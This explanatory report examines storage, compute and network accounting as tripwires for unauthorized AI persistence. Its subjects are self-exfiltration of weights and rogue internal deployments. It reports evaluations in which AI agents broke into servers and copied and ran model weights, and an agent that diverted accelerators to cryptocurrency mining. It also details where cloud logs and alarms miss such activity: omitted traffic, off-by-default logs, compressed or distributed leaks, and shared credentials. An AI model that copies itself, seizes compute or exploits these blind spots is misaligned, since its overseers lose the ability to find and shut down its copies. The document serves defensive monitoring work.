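# Storage and compute accounting as tripwires for unauthorized AI persistence

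## What unauthorized AI persistence is and how resource records could reveal it

Unauthorized AI persistence occurs when an AI model, or something a model set up, continues to exist or run without approval from anyone with the authority to give it. For example, a model might copy itself to a rented server, or start a second instance of itself on its developer's machines and leave it running after the task is over. People usually stop a misbehaving program by switching it off, but they can only switch off the copies they know about.

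Every copy of a model, though, takes up disk space, needs chips to run, and has to cross a network to move. Companies that operate large computer systems already record their use of storage, computing power, and networks, mostly for billing and planning purchases. One way to look for unauthorized persistence is to search those records for use that nobody can explain. This requires no judgment about what a model was thinking, because a copy takes up the same space either way. However, AI developers use so much storage and computing power, and so irregularly, that a small addition might go unnoticed.

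### Weights, accelerators and egress

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called *weights*. Training adjusts the weights until the model's output is good enough. After that, anyone with the weights and some widely available software can run the model to produce output, which is called *inference*. Training and inference both need *accelerators*, chips that do huge numbers of multiplications at once. Most are GPUs (graphics processing units), and Google makes its own kind, the TPU. Training a large model can take months and machines fail during that time, so developers regularly save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, often with the extra data needed to resume training. Any large AI developer has a great many legitimate checkpoints, and an unauthorized copy of the weights would look much like them.

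*Egress* is data leaving a defined network boundary, such as the edge of a company's computing cluster. Copying a leading model's weights across that boundary would create a lot of egress, because the weights can total several terabytes.

### Four forms of persistence

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), which assesses the risks from its model Claude Mythos Preview, defines two of the forms. In *self-exfiltration*, a model copies weights (its own or possibly another model's) to an outside server and sets up software there that lets the copy run and pay for, or steal, more computing power. A developer monitoring its own resource use would need to catch this while the weights are being copied out, because afterwards the copy uses someone else's disks and chips.

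The second definition covers a *persistent rogue internal deployment*, in which a model launches an instance of itself, with reduced safeguards, that runs unmonitored on the developer's own systems for a sustained period. Anthropic classifies episodes shorter than a few days under a different risk. The instance might have its own accelerators, or it might be a client with specially privileged access to the API, the interface through which programs send requests to a running model. An instance with its own accelerators occupies chips that someone else probably wanted to use. A privileged client uses a service that is already expected to be busy, so it adds requests but may not change which chips are in use.

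A copy can also sit in internal storage without running. It uses disk space but no accelerator time, and it could be the first stage of either of the other two forms. The last form is much smaller, such as a script, a user account, a scheduled job (a command that the system runs at set times), or a note in a file that a later instance of the model will read. A few hundred bytes are enough to carry an instruction from one session to the next. Anthropic expects to catch plans spreading between instances because employees and automated monitors read the text channels involved. This is a sensible approach, since no storage meter would register a note.

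| Form | Storage | Accelerators | Network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy outside the developer's systems | Nothing extra at the developer | Nothing extra at the developer | Usually one very large outbound transfer |
| Hidden copy in internal storage | The full size of the weights | None | Internal traffic only |
| Instance on its own internal accelerators | Possibly none, if it loads an existing copy | Continuous use | Little |
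| Instance using privileged API access | Almost none | Shared with a legitimate service | A stream of requests |
| Scripts, accounts, scheduled jobs, notes | Bytes to kilobytes | None, or brief | Little |

A model could persist without authorization even if it had no drive to survive. Anthropic considered the most likely cause of a self-exfiltration attempt to be an especially egregious workaround during a long, difficult task, and found it somewhat plausible that a model would start a rogue deployment to get around permissions or rate limits. It rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for earlier models. It also listed "broad-based compute-use monitoring" as a weak safeguard against rogue deployments. Anthropic reasoned that accelerators are valuable and that many employees do work that could lead them to notice unwanted use. Those employees would have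 a good chance of finding the problem by accident, whereas systematic accounting would be a deliberate check for it.

### Tripwires, ledgers and residuals

A *tripwire* is a condition, set in advance, that raises an alarm or stops an activity when something meets it. For resource use, the condition compares two quantities. One comes from a meter: bytes on disk, accelerator-hours, bytes sent. The other comes from a *ledger*, the record of resource use against which somebody checks the activity, such as a list of approved jobs and what each should consume. The difference is the *residual*:

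residual = measured use − use that authorized activity explains

In a perfectly kept system the residual would be zero and any positive number would be suspicious. Real systems have crashed jobs, forgotten files and late entries, so the residual has a *baseline*, an expected level and variation during normal work. A simple tripwire fires when

residual > baseline mean + *k* × baseline standard deviation

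where *k* is a number that the operator chooses.

A hypothetical cluster of 1,000 accelerators can deliver 24,000 accelerator-hours a day. Suppose that an average of 550 of the hours used each day go unexplained, with a standard deviation of 50. An unapproved instance on eight accelerators adds 192 hours, which raises the unexplained total to 742, almost four standard deviations above the mean. An instance on a single accelerator adds only 24 hours, about half a standard deviation, and would go unnoticed. Better accounting would help more here than a more sophisticated alarm, because if the standard deviation were only 5 hours, the single accelerator would be detectable too.

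Lowering *k* catches smaller copies but raises the *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm. When real cases are very rare, even a low false-positive rate can greatly reduce *precision*, the share of alarms that are real.

An alarm leaves the activity running and depends on someone responding in time, while an enforced limit applies even when no one is watching but also restricts legitimate work. Anthropic's egress bandwidth controls are limits. They cap the rate at which data can leave sensitive environments, so moving multi-terabyte weights takes longer and is easier to detect. Even if the cap doesn't stop a transfer, it gives people more time to respond to an alarm. Some tools can do either job, such as *data-loss prevention* (DLP) software, which finds protected data in storage or in transit and reports or blocks its movement.

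### From billing records to intrusion detection

The idea of using accounting records for security dates back at least to James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a report that the consultant James Anderson delivered to a customer that ran a set of mainframes. The customer already collected daily records of who had run which jobs for its accounting programs, and kept several years of them on tape. Anderson reasoned that a security officer could use these records to establish a "normal" range for each user's working hours, computer time and volume of data, then examine anything outside it.

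Anderson was mostly concerned with what is now called the *insider threat*, harm by someone with legitimate access (today, possibly an AI agent), and with outsiders who had managed to get in. He sorted internal offenders by how hard they would be to detect. A masquerader uses another person's account. Because the real owner keeps working, the masquerader's activity is "extra" use and should raise the totals. This extra use is essentially the residual. A legitimate user who abuses authorized access may produce no extra use at all, and Anderson said no satisfactory statistical method would catch minor cases, such as someone who printed Snoopy calendars or pulled two additional records. A clandestine user has seized control of the machine and can suppress the records themselves. To detect this kind of user, Anderson suggested measuring from outside whether the processor, memory and storage were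 busy or idle, and comparing the result with the internal logs. He thought this might "possibly (a very weak possibly)" work. He also wanted each major component to keep its own independent trail, since an intruder would find it harder to suppress all of them.

The categories apply fairly well to AI agents. An agent running jobs under a researcher's credentials is a masquerader, one that slightly overuses its own permissions is Anderson's legitimate user, and one with administrator control of a cluster could become the clandestine user.

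Anderson's prototype flagged any session more than 2.58 standard deviations from the mean for similar sessions. (He described this as the five percent range. For a normal distribution it is closer to one percent, a reminder of how easily such thresholds acquire the wrong meaning.)

Dorothy Denning, then at the research institute SRI International, generalized the approach in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She hypothesized that breaking into or abusing a system involves using it abnormally, so records of use should be enough to detect many kinds of attack. Her design keeps a statistical profile for each combination of user and resource. Some profiles count events, some time the intervals between them, and some measure consumption, such as the processor time a program takes in one run. In one version of the test, a new observation is abnormal if it lies more than *d* standard deviations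 from the mean of the earlier ones. Denning noted that Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability of this happening by chance at 1/*d*², whatever the shape of the distribution. For *d* = 4 the bound is 6.25 percent, which is weak, because a system making thousands of comparisons a day could still produce many false alarms. Among her examples was a computer virus, which might show up as growth in the storage that executable files occupy. An AI model that copies itself poses a similar detection problem, but its files are much larger.

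The best-known success of the method was an accident. In August 1986 the accounts for the computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California failed to balance. According to *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988), somebody had created a new account without a billing address, so the computer had recorded use that it could not charge to anyone. The discrepancy was 75 cents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Astronomer Snared Spy Ring*. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who worked on the laboratory's computers, told the newspaper that he would have thought nothing of a $1,000 error. Over the next ten months he and his colleagues watched an intruder in West Germany attack about 450 computers, many of them military, and get into more than 30.

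The story is only partial evidence that small discrepancies expose intruders. The 75 cents stood out because the laboratory expected its accounts to balance exactly. The laboratory soon had another clue, when the National Computer Security Center wrote that someone at the laboratory had tried to break into one of the center's machines. Deleting the odd account did not get rid of the intruder, who later tried to alter the accounting records and disabled accounting and audit trails wherever he could. Stoll and his colleagues followed him by attaching printers to the incoming lines, out of reach of the machines he controlled, much as Anderson had recommended. Their own files were misleading at first because the system clocks had drifted by several minutes and the local network's clock by several hours.

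### How close models are to doing this

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR concluded that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR also concluded that the agents could not have made such a deployment highly robust, and it added in a later *Progress Report* (2026) that they could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation. METR expected both limits to loosen within months.

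*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's capability to copy itself when told to from its propensity to try unprompted. Most tests measure capability. RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark, splits replication into obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, deploying them on new machines and persisting there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks. But RepliBench scores these steps separately, and a model that can do each one might still fail to carry them out in sequence. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) from the UK government's AI Security Institute put success on the institute's own simplified self-replication tests at 5 percent in 2023 and 60 percent in 2025. The institute had no evidence of models spontaneously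 attempting to replicate, although an experimental agent called ROME did divert accelerators to mining cryptocurrency during its training.

Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, tested the whole sequence. They told an agent to break into a server running a vulnerable web application, extract login credentials, copy over a model's weights along with the software to run it, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B managed this in 16 of 48 runs, on a single accelerator. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B managed it in 9 of 47, a figure that leaves out 77 runs in which the model refused the task. Claude models cannot reach their own weights, so they copied the larger Qwen model's instead, and their results show where the progress came from:

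| Runs that reached each stage | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed to the task | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| Gained full control of the server | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Put the weights on it | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Started the model software | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Got a working copy | 2 | 6 | 29 |

Breaking in was easy for all three by design. Each server had a single simple flaw and no firewall or intrusion detection, and the agent knew its address. The improvement came almost entirely in moving and running the weights, the stages that consume resources. Opus 4.5 put about 119 gigabytes on the target in 32 runs (middle column) and ended up with a working copy in 6 of them, so a storage meter could have registered the transfer in 26 runs that the researchers counted as failures.

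In another experiment, the team gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a virtual machine in Canada. The model copied itself to the United States, and the copies spread to Finland and India. The whole process took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each replication taking 30 to 60 minutes. By comparison, enterprises take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a Mandiant figure cited by Air and colleagues. A weekly check of storage accounts would therefore show what had happened, but too late to prevent it.

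The researchers list large file transfers, unusual accelerator use and new model-serving processes among the signals of a replicating agent, but explain that these may be hard to use because agents chose different transfer methods from run to run and companies that work with large models routinely move them. In a minority of successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public repository, after working out for itself that they were available there. An egress meter on the original machine would have recorded almost nothing. An agent could not do this with a secret model, so egress is a better signal for a proprietary developer than this experiment might suggest.

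These tests involve breaking into someone else's server. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test that is closer to a rogue internal deployment. An agent has to keep a service running on a cluster while an automated process periodically shuts parts of it down to reclaim resources, and the evaluators check whether the agent responds by replicating itself. They count ignoring resource quotas, which are limits on recorded resource use, among the dangers. This kind of pressure does seem to matter. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which over half of the language models tested attempted self-replication under operational pressure on a cluster.

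In October 2026 Anthropic reported that small models might within months be able to spread by themselves to cheap internet-connected devices. In one experiment it ran a small model across 15 Android TV boxes. In simplified tests with some security steps removed, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish, while models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (individual weights) struggled to complete the process, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) collects objections from critics, who say that the controlling model ran elsewhere and that the experiments do not show self-replication at all. Even if Anthropic is right about the timing, resource accounting can do little here, because nobody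 keeps storage or compute records for a television box, and a model whose weights are already public can reach one without passing through any developer's systems.

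## How much storage, compute and traffic a copy needs

A developer can estimate in advance what an unauthorized copy of its model would consume, mostly from the size of the weights. That size determines the disk space the copy takes up, the time it takes to move, and the minimum number of accelerators it needs to run.

### Size and transfer time

The formula for the size is

size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

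A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up a trillion bytes, or 1 terabyte (TB). The developer chooses the number of bits. Sixteen was standard for years, but some of the largest open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) now use 4 bits for most of their parameters, which makes the files about a quarter of the size they would be at 16 bits.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one of these. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and 4-bit weights, so the formula gives 1.4 TB. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the actual download at 1.56 TB. The extra 11 percent is probably scaling factors, which 4-bit formats need to cover both large and small numbers, and some parts of the model that Moonshot kept at higher precision.

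Headline parameter counts can also be too low. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model from another Chinese company, gives 552 billion "backbone" parameters, but a lookup memory called Engram adds 196 billion more, so the headline figure leaves out about a quarter of the model. Errors like these hardly matter for a rough estimate, but they would matter for a tripwire that looked for files of a particular size.

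Further training changes the values of the weights but usually not their number, so size alone can't reliably distinguish one version of a model from the next. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with more training. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot released the model's weights in November 2026.

The time needed to move a copy is

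transfer time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ rate in bits per second

Transferring 1 TB takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. Both times are minimums, because slow disks, network overhead and other traffic delay real transfers. Egress limits rely on transfers taking longer at lower bandwidth.

An attacker could also send the weights from many machines at once. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of a model. For a 1 TB model, each server would send 100 megabytes (MB), which takes eight seconds at 100 megabits per second. A meter on any single server would record very little traffic, but 1 TB would still cross the network boundary. They contrast such fast leaks, which could finish before anyone intervenes,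 with leaks over days or weeks that an incident-response team might catch. A leak over months or years might deliver a model that was no longer worth having.

### What a running copy needs

A copy can be stored on disk, but it can run only if it fits in the accelerators' own memory, which is much faster and scarcer. All the weights normally have to be there at once, even if the model uses only some of them for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for any one token, but the next token may need different ones.

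Each conversation takes up memory too. Every layer of a typical language model has a number of *key-value heads*, and for each token so far, each head stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. This working memory is the *KV cache*. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives its size as

cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per list × bytes per number × tokens

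Llama-3-70B, an older open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads each. For every token, each head stores a key and a value, both lists of 128 numbers at 2 bytes per number, so each token takes 327,680 bytes. A conversation of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, would therefore need 42 gigabytes (GB) in addition to the 140 GB for the weights.

The minimum hardware follows from the sum:

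minimum accelerators = (weights + caches) ÷ memory per accelerator, rounded up

Llama-3-70B with one such conversation needs three accelerators with 80 GB each. Among newer chips, NVIDIA lists 288 GB for its Rubin GPU, and AMD lists 432 GB for its MI455X. The weights of a 1 TB model would fit on four Rubins or three MI455Xs, with some room left for conversations.

In practice a model often needs more chips than the formula gives, because temporary results also take up memory and operators tend to divide a model among 4, 8 or 16 chips. NVIDIA's DGX B300, a server with eight GPUs, has 2.1 TB of GPU memory, so by the formula six GPUs could hold Kimi K3's 1.56 TB. But vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the team behind a widely used open-source program for running models, recommends all eight and warns that the model barely fits. The model needs at least 16 of the earlier B200 GPUs.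 Storing each weight in fewer bits reduces the requirement. An earlier post by vLLM (2026) gives four GPUs for DeepSeek-V3.2 at 8 bits and two at 4 bits.

The KV cache used to take up a lot of memory in a busy instance, but developers have been shrinking it. Llama-3.1-405B needs 516 kilobytes per token and DeepSeek-V3 needs 70, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs 890 bytes. At that rate, a conversation of a million tokens needs less than 1 GB, plus a small fixed amount for the most recent tokens, whereas Llama-3-70B would need 328 GB. Kimi K3 instead uses a fixed-size memory in 69 of its 93 layers, though the cache in the other 24 still grows with the conversation. With designs like these, an unauthorized instance that was having only a few conversations would need far more memory for the weights than for the caches. A busy one could still need a lot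 for both, since at 890 bytes per token, about 1,100 conversations of a million tokens each would take up another terabyte.

An instance can occupy accelerators without keeping them busy. According to Singh's figures, an NVIDIA H100 can do about 295 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. Generating text for a single conversation requires only about one operation per byte with 16-bit weights, because the chip has to read the weights again for every token. The arithmetic units would therefore be idle more than 99 percent of the time. An unauthorized instance working alone on one task might run this way, in which case a meter that counted arithmetic operations would register little activity, but a record of allocated accelerators would include every one the instance occupied.

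### The footprint at an invented developer

Whether these amounts are noticeable depends on what else the developer is doing. Suppose a developer has a 1 TB model, 50 petabytes (50,000 TB) of storage and 20,000 accelerators. Its outbound traffic averages 1,000 GB a day, with a standard deviation of 50 GB.

These numbers are reasonably realistic, if small for a leading company. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, most of them stored at 4 bits, so it takes up at least 0.8 TB (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). NVIDIA's reference design for a 100-megawatt data center holds 40,000 Rubin GPUs, twice as many as the invented fleet. The traffic figure comes from Rinberg and colleagues, who estimate that a 1 TB model could be sent out in about a day if outbound traffic was 1,000 GB a day. (They write "1000Gb", which usually means gigabits, but the estimate is only correct for gigabytes.) The storage figure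 is just a round number.

Eight accelerators is a sensible assumption for the instance that has its own. Four might be enough, but eight is a common server size and would leave about 1.1 TB for conversations on a DGX B300.

| Form of persistence | Storage | Accelerators | Network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy sent outside | Nothing extra | Nothing extra | 1,000 GB outbound, equal to a full day's egress |
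| Hidden copy in internal storage | 1 TB, or 0.002% of the total | None | 1,000 GB of internal traffic, once |
| Instance on its own accelerators | None, or 1 TB if it keeps its own copy | 8, or 0.04% of the fleet | Up to 1,000 GB of internal traffic to load the weights, then little |
| Unapproved client of a running model | Almost none | None of its own | Roughly 40 to 130 MB of generated text a day, usually internal |
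| Scripts, accounts, scheduled jobs, notes | A few kilobytes | None, or brief | A few kilobytes |

The same terabyte is a tiny share of the invented developer's storage, but about as much data as the developer normally sends out in a day. Language models mostly send out text, which is compact, so a company can serve a great many customers while sending out less data in a day than its model's weights take up. The developer's normal traffic averages about 93 megabits per second. A thief who copied the weights at 100 megabits per second would roughly double that for 22 hours, and the day's total would be 20 standard deviations above the mean.

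That advantage isn't guaranteed. For a developer with ten times the traffic and ten times the variation, the same copy would be a rise of two standard deviations, and a service that generated video could easily have more traffic than that. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that compression can also shrink the data an attacker must move by 16 to 100 times. The figure of about 16 was measured on a small model, and the higher figures were inferred from tests on larger ones. Those ratios start from 16-bit weights, so the invented model, already at 8 bits, would shrink by 8 to 50 times, to between 125 and 20 GB. Moving 125 GB would add 2.5 standard deviations to daily egress, and moving 20 GB would add less than half of one.

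### What each resource could reveal

Outbound traffic could reveal a copy being sent out of the developer's systems. In the simplest case, the signal is very large but brief. At 10 gigabits per second the transfer takes 13 minutes, and afterwards the only evidence inside those systems may be a log entry. Monitoring outbound traffic would not reveal a copy that stays inside.

Storage records could expose a hidden internal copy, which remains available for inspection until somebody deletes it. But the hypothetical developer has room for 50,000 such copies, so nobody would notice one more by watching the total. The developer would need to know what each terabyte is for. Storage records could also help find a running instance, but only if the instance had made its own copy of the weights instead of loading an approved one.

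Accelerator records could expose a running instance whether or not it had made a copy. Eight accelerators are 20 times as large a share of the hypothetical fleet as 1 TB is of storage. A smaller model would use a smaller share. Llama-3-70B, for example, fits on a single Rubin accelerator with room for a long conversation, which would be 0.005 percent of the fleet.

An unapproved client of a running model adds only requests, so it is much harder to detect from storage, compute and traffic. In vLLM's tests, Kimi K3 generated 118 tokens per second for a single user, or 370 with a technique that drafts several tokens at a time. At those speeds, a client running all day would generate 10 to 32 million tokens. At about four bytes of English text per token, that is the 40 to 130 MB in the table. Its requests could be larger than the answers, since agents often resend the whole conversation each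 time, but a thousand requests of a million tokens each would still total only about 4 GB. The client would also need cache memory while active, perhaps under 1 GB with a recent design. It could add little computation, because a server can read the weights once for a whole batch of conversations. The developer would have a better chance of finding the client in a log of who sent each request.

The scripts, accounts and notes that a model might leave behind take up far less space than a copy of the model. One copy is as large as 250 million files of 4 kilobytes each, so finding these smaller traces depends on examining file contents and checking which accounts and jobs exist.

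## Cloud audit records: where the numbers come from and whether they can be trusted

An extra terabyte of storage or eight extra accelerators in use can trigger an alarm only if a record counts them. Clouds and data centers keep at least six kinds of record that might. Engineers and accountants designed most of these for troubleshooting and billing, and the records tend to have gaps where neither group needed to look. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, documents its records in enough detail to show many of these gaps.

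### Six kinds of record

The *control plane* is the part of a cloud that creates, changes and deletes things such as machines, user accounts and permissions. AWS's CloudTrail service logs requests to it, called *management events*, by default, according to AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events*. Each entry gives the identity behind the request, the time, the network address and the settings. Entries arrive after about five minutes on average, but AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* says this isn't guaranteed. Customers can look through the last 90 days for free on a page described in AWS's *How CloudTrail works*, but to keep entries longer they have to set up a *trail*, which copies them to storage.

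A control-plane log records requests, so it might show that somebody created a machine with eight accelerators but not how hard the machine worked. It can also reveal actions that use too little compute or storage to register on a usage meter. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes an intruder who stole a developer's access token, moved into the company's automated software pipeline and created a new administrator role in under 72 hours. Google Cloud says an alert for automated accounts that create administrators would have fired immediately, and a similar rule could catch an account that an AI model set up for itself.

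Reading or writing the contents of a file is a *data event*. CloudTrail leaves these out by default because there can be a huge number of them, and customers pay extra to record them. A developer who kept the default settings would know who created the storage area for its weights, but not who had read the weights. Even the paid log has left out failed authentication and the actions that AWS's S3 storage service takes automatically under customers' rules for aging files, which appeared only in a separate S3 log. AWS will add these entries from December 21, 2026. They will be charged at the usual rate, and AWS tells customers how to exclude them to avoid the charge.

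A *network flow log* records how many bytes pass between network addresses but not their contents, so it can't show whether a transfer contained model weights or video. Customers have to turn on the AWS version, VPC Flow Logs. Each record covers up to 10 minutes of traffic by default, or up to 1 minute if the customer chooses, according to AWS's *Flow log records*. The record identifies the network interface (a machine's virtual network card) that carried the traffic, but not the person or program responsible.

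AWS's *Flow log limitations* lists ten kinds of traffic that the logs never capture. Most are low-volume housekeeping, such as clock synchronization, where a terabyte of model weights would be hard to hide. A more worrying problem is that AWS sometimes skips records because of a capacity limit or an internal error. The customer's bill then includes more records than the log, so comparing the two would show that records are missing but wouldn't recover them.

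*Storage inventories* are periodic lists of files with their sizes and dates. AWS can produce one daily or weekly for S3. A copy made and deleted between two lists would appear in neither, and the lists don't show who read a file.

On a shared cluster, a program called a *scheduler* assigns jobs to accelerators. Its accounting records, if the operator has turned them on, usually show who submitted each job, which resources the scheduler allocated and when the job started and ended. They are probably the best record of authorized computing that most clusters have, but they omit anything started outside the scheduler.

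Finally, the *bill* converts all of this use into money and attributes it to an account, or to a project if somebody has labeled the resources. AWS Cost Anomaly Detection checks for unusual spending about three times a day, but AWS warns that detection can take up to 24 hours because billing data can arrive that late. The tool used to compare an unfinished calendar day with the full totals of earlier days, which delayed detection further. It now compares the latest 24 hours with the equivalent periods on previous days (AWS, 2025).

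An alarm about the total can also be hard to trace. AWS's FAQ gives the example of a $1,000 anomaly made up of 20 increases of about $50 each. The tool lists at most ten causes, which would account for no more than half of that increase.

### One theft in every record

Suppose an AI agent at the hypothetical developer from the previous section creates a virtual machine (a share of a physical computer that behaves like a separate one). The machine reads the 1 TB weights file from cloud storage, then sends it to an outside server. Both transfers run at 10 gigabits per second, so the whole operation takes roughly half an hour.

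| Record | What it contains | When it arrives | Identity in the record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control-plane log | One request to create a machine | About 5 minutes later | The agent's credential |
| Data-access log | The reads of the weights file, if the developer turned this log on | About 5 minutes after each read | The machine's own role |
| Flow log | 1 TB in and 1 TB out, in records of 1 to 10 minutes | Minutes after each interval ends | The machine's network interface |
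| Storage inventory | Nothing new, because the original file is unchanged | The next day or week | None |
| Scheduler records | Nothing, if the agent bypassed the scheduler | Never | None |
| Bill | Under an hour of machine time and 1 TB of outbound data | Up to a day later | The account |

Only the first three could raise an alarm before the transfer finishes, and two of those are off by default. The control-plane entry arrives early enough but looks like thousands of harmless entries, since creating machines is routine. The flow log shows the strongest signal, a doubling of the day's outbound traffic.

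The same terabyte adds only $90 to the bill at 9 cents per gigabyte, a fairly typical list price. If the developer's 20,000 accelerators cost $2 an hour each, they cost $960,000 a day, about 10,000 times as much, so an alarm on total spending would miss the $90. An alarm on outbound data alone could work, but Cost Anomaly Detection evaluates spending by service, account, label or cost category. It breaks costs down by type of use only to explain an anomaly it has already found.

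The absence of a job from the scheduler's records is useful if someone compares those records with the control-plane log. A machine that exists but has no matching job is a residual, and software could check for residuals every few minutes.

The records also identify the culprit in four different ways. To connect them, an investigator would start with the creation entry, which normally includes the new machine's identifier and network interface. Flow logs don't show the machine fetching the temporary credentials for its role, because it gets them from a special local address, and traffic to that address is one of ten kinds the logs omit. Investigators may need to act quickly. Google Cloud estimates that they can copy a machine's disk in 10 to 30 minutes if access is arranged in advance, but that the contents of its memory are lost if somebody shuts it down first.

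### Protecting the records

Like Anderson's clandestine user, an agent with enough permissions could also alter the records. According to Google Cloud, sophisticated state-sponsored groups and nearly all major ransomware gangs already tamper with evidence, for example by deleting logs and *snapshots* (saved copies of a disk).

The simplest protection is to send the records to a separate account with different administrators. An agent that controlled the research account could then stop new records but couldn't change or delete the old ones. CloudTrail also logs changes to logging, so stopping the records would usually leave a trace. Someone would still have to look for it, because AWS notes that deleting flow logs doesn't affect network performance, so no slowdown would alert anyone. Separation also fails if one administrator or one stolen credential can reach both accounts.

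*Append-only storage* accepts new entries but prevents anyone from changing or deleting old ones until a set date. Google Cloud recommends a related control, which requires a second person's approval before anyone can clear logs or delete snapshots. Both controls protect existing entries, but neither checks whether they are accurate. If an agent falsely labels its job as an approved evaluation, append-only storage will preserve that label.

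*Hash chaining* makes changes detectable instead of preventing them. A *hash* is a short number computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file gives a different one. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes a chain with one link per hour:

digest(*t*) = hashes of the log files from hour *t*, plus signature(*t* − 1)

signature(*t*) = sign(digest(*t*), AWS's private key)

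If someone edits a log file, its hash no longer matches the one recorded in the digest. If they edit the digest too, its signature no longer matches, and only AWS has the key to make a new one. Each digest contains the previous digest's signature, so removing a digest leaves a visible gap in the chain. AWS produces a digest even for an hour without any log files, so the chain can also be used to prove that AWS delivered none.

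Log file integrity validation is on by default for new trails created in the web console, according to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*. However, turning it on only produces the digests, and the customer has to run the check. The check covers only the log files that the digests list, so it doesn't examine a forged file that someone adds to the same folder. It also can't detect events that the trail's settings excluded.

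The validation results are easy to misread. In one of AWS's examples, 22 of 23 digests are valid and "63/63 log files valid" appears underneath. The 63 don't include any files from the hour with the bad digest, which nobody can verify. A developer that built a similar chain in its own data center would need to keep the signing key away from the machines it was monitoring. Otherwise an intruder who controlled those machines could rewrite the logs and sign them again.

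A second measurement can catch records that were falsified at the source. If a compromised machine reports sending 10 GB but its network switch counted 1,010 GB, comparing the two exposes the missing terabyte. The switch's count doesn't show who sent the data, though, and the two counts would match if a theft were disguised as an approved transfer. Comparing the records also requires synchronized clocks, which Stoll's investigation lacked.

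Cloud customers can't normally install their own switches. AWS lets them copy traffic to another machine for inspection, but the copy is only a partly independent check on AWS's flow logs because AWS's systems produce both. AWS's *Traffic Mirroring limitations* lists five kinds of traffic that the service can't copy, including clock synchronization and requests to the address that supplies credentials. Flow logs also omit all five.

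### When many agents share one credential

An accurate record may still not identify who made a request. CloudTrail attributes a request to a key, a user or a *role*, which is a set of permissions that different people and programs can take on temporarily. The role in one of AWS's sample entries is "Admin", and the identity in another is "Unknown". If a hundred agents use the same key, each entry could have come from any of them.

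Sharing also weakens statistical alarms. If *n* agents behave independently and the daily use of each has a standard deviation of σ, then

standard deviation of their combined use = σ × √*n*

Suppose each agent reads about 20 GB a day, with a standard deviation of 10 GB, and one of them reads an extra 60 GB. If that agent has its own credential, its total is six standard deviations above its mean. If it shares a credential with 99 others and they all behave independently, the combined standard deviation is 100 GB, so the extra 60 GB is only 0.6 standard deviations. Agents that work on related tasks probably don't behave independently, which would make the extra reading even harder to detect.

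Revoking a shared credential also stops the other 99 agents, so an operator might reasonably hesitate, particularly if the alarm could be false.

Human intruders exploit a similar ambiguity. In 2025 a group that Google Cloud links to North Korea stole a token for a highly privileged *service account*, an identity meant for programs, and used it to move through a cryptocurrency company's systems. Requests made with such a token appear to come from the legitimate program. Giving every agent its own short-lived credential would help with both problems. AWS roles partly allow this, because the log records a session name for each use of a role. But the program that starts the session usually chooses the name, so an agent that can start its own sessions might choose a misleading one unless a rule prevents it.

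### How well alarms have caught stolen computing

Two common crimes resemble forms of AI persistence. In *cryptomining*, intruders run software on someone else's machines to earn cryptocurrency, much as an unauthorized model instance would occupy accelerators. In *LLMjacking*, they use stolen credentials to send requests to a language model that someone else pays for, as an unapproved client of a running model might. A model that had escaped its developer might have to steal computing power from strangers, and the victims' alarms would then matter more than the developer's.

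Google Cloud's September 2022 report found cryptomining in 65 percent of compromised cloud accounts. Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report 10 Is Out* (2024) quotes Google's report for the first half of 2024, which attributed nearly 59 percent of intrusions to cryptomining.

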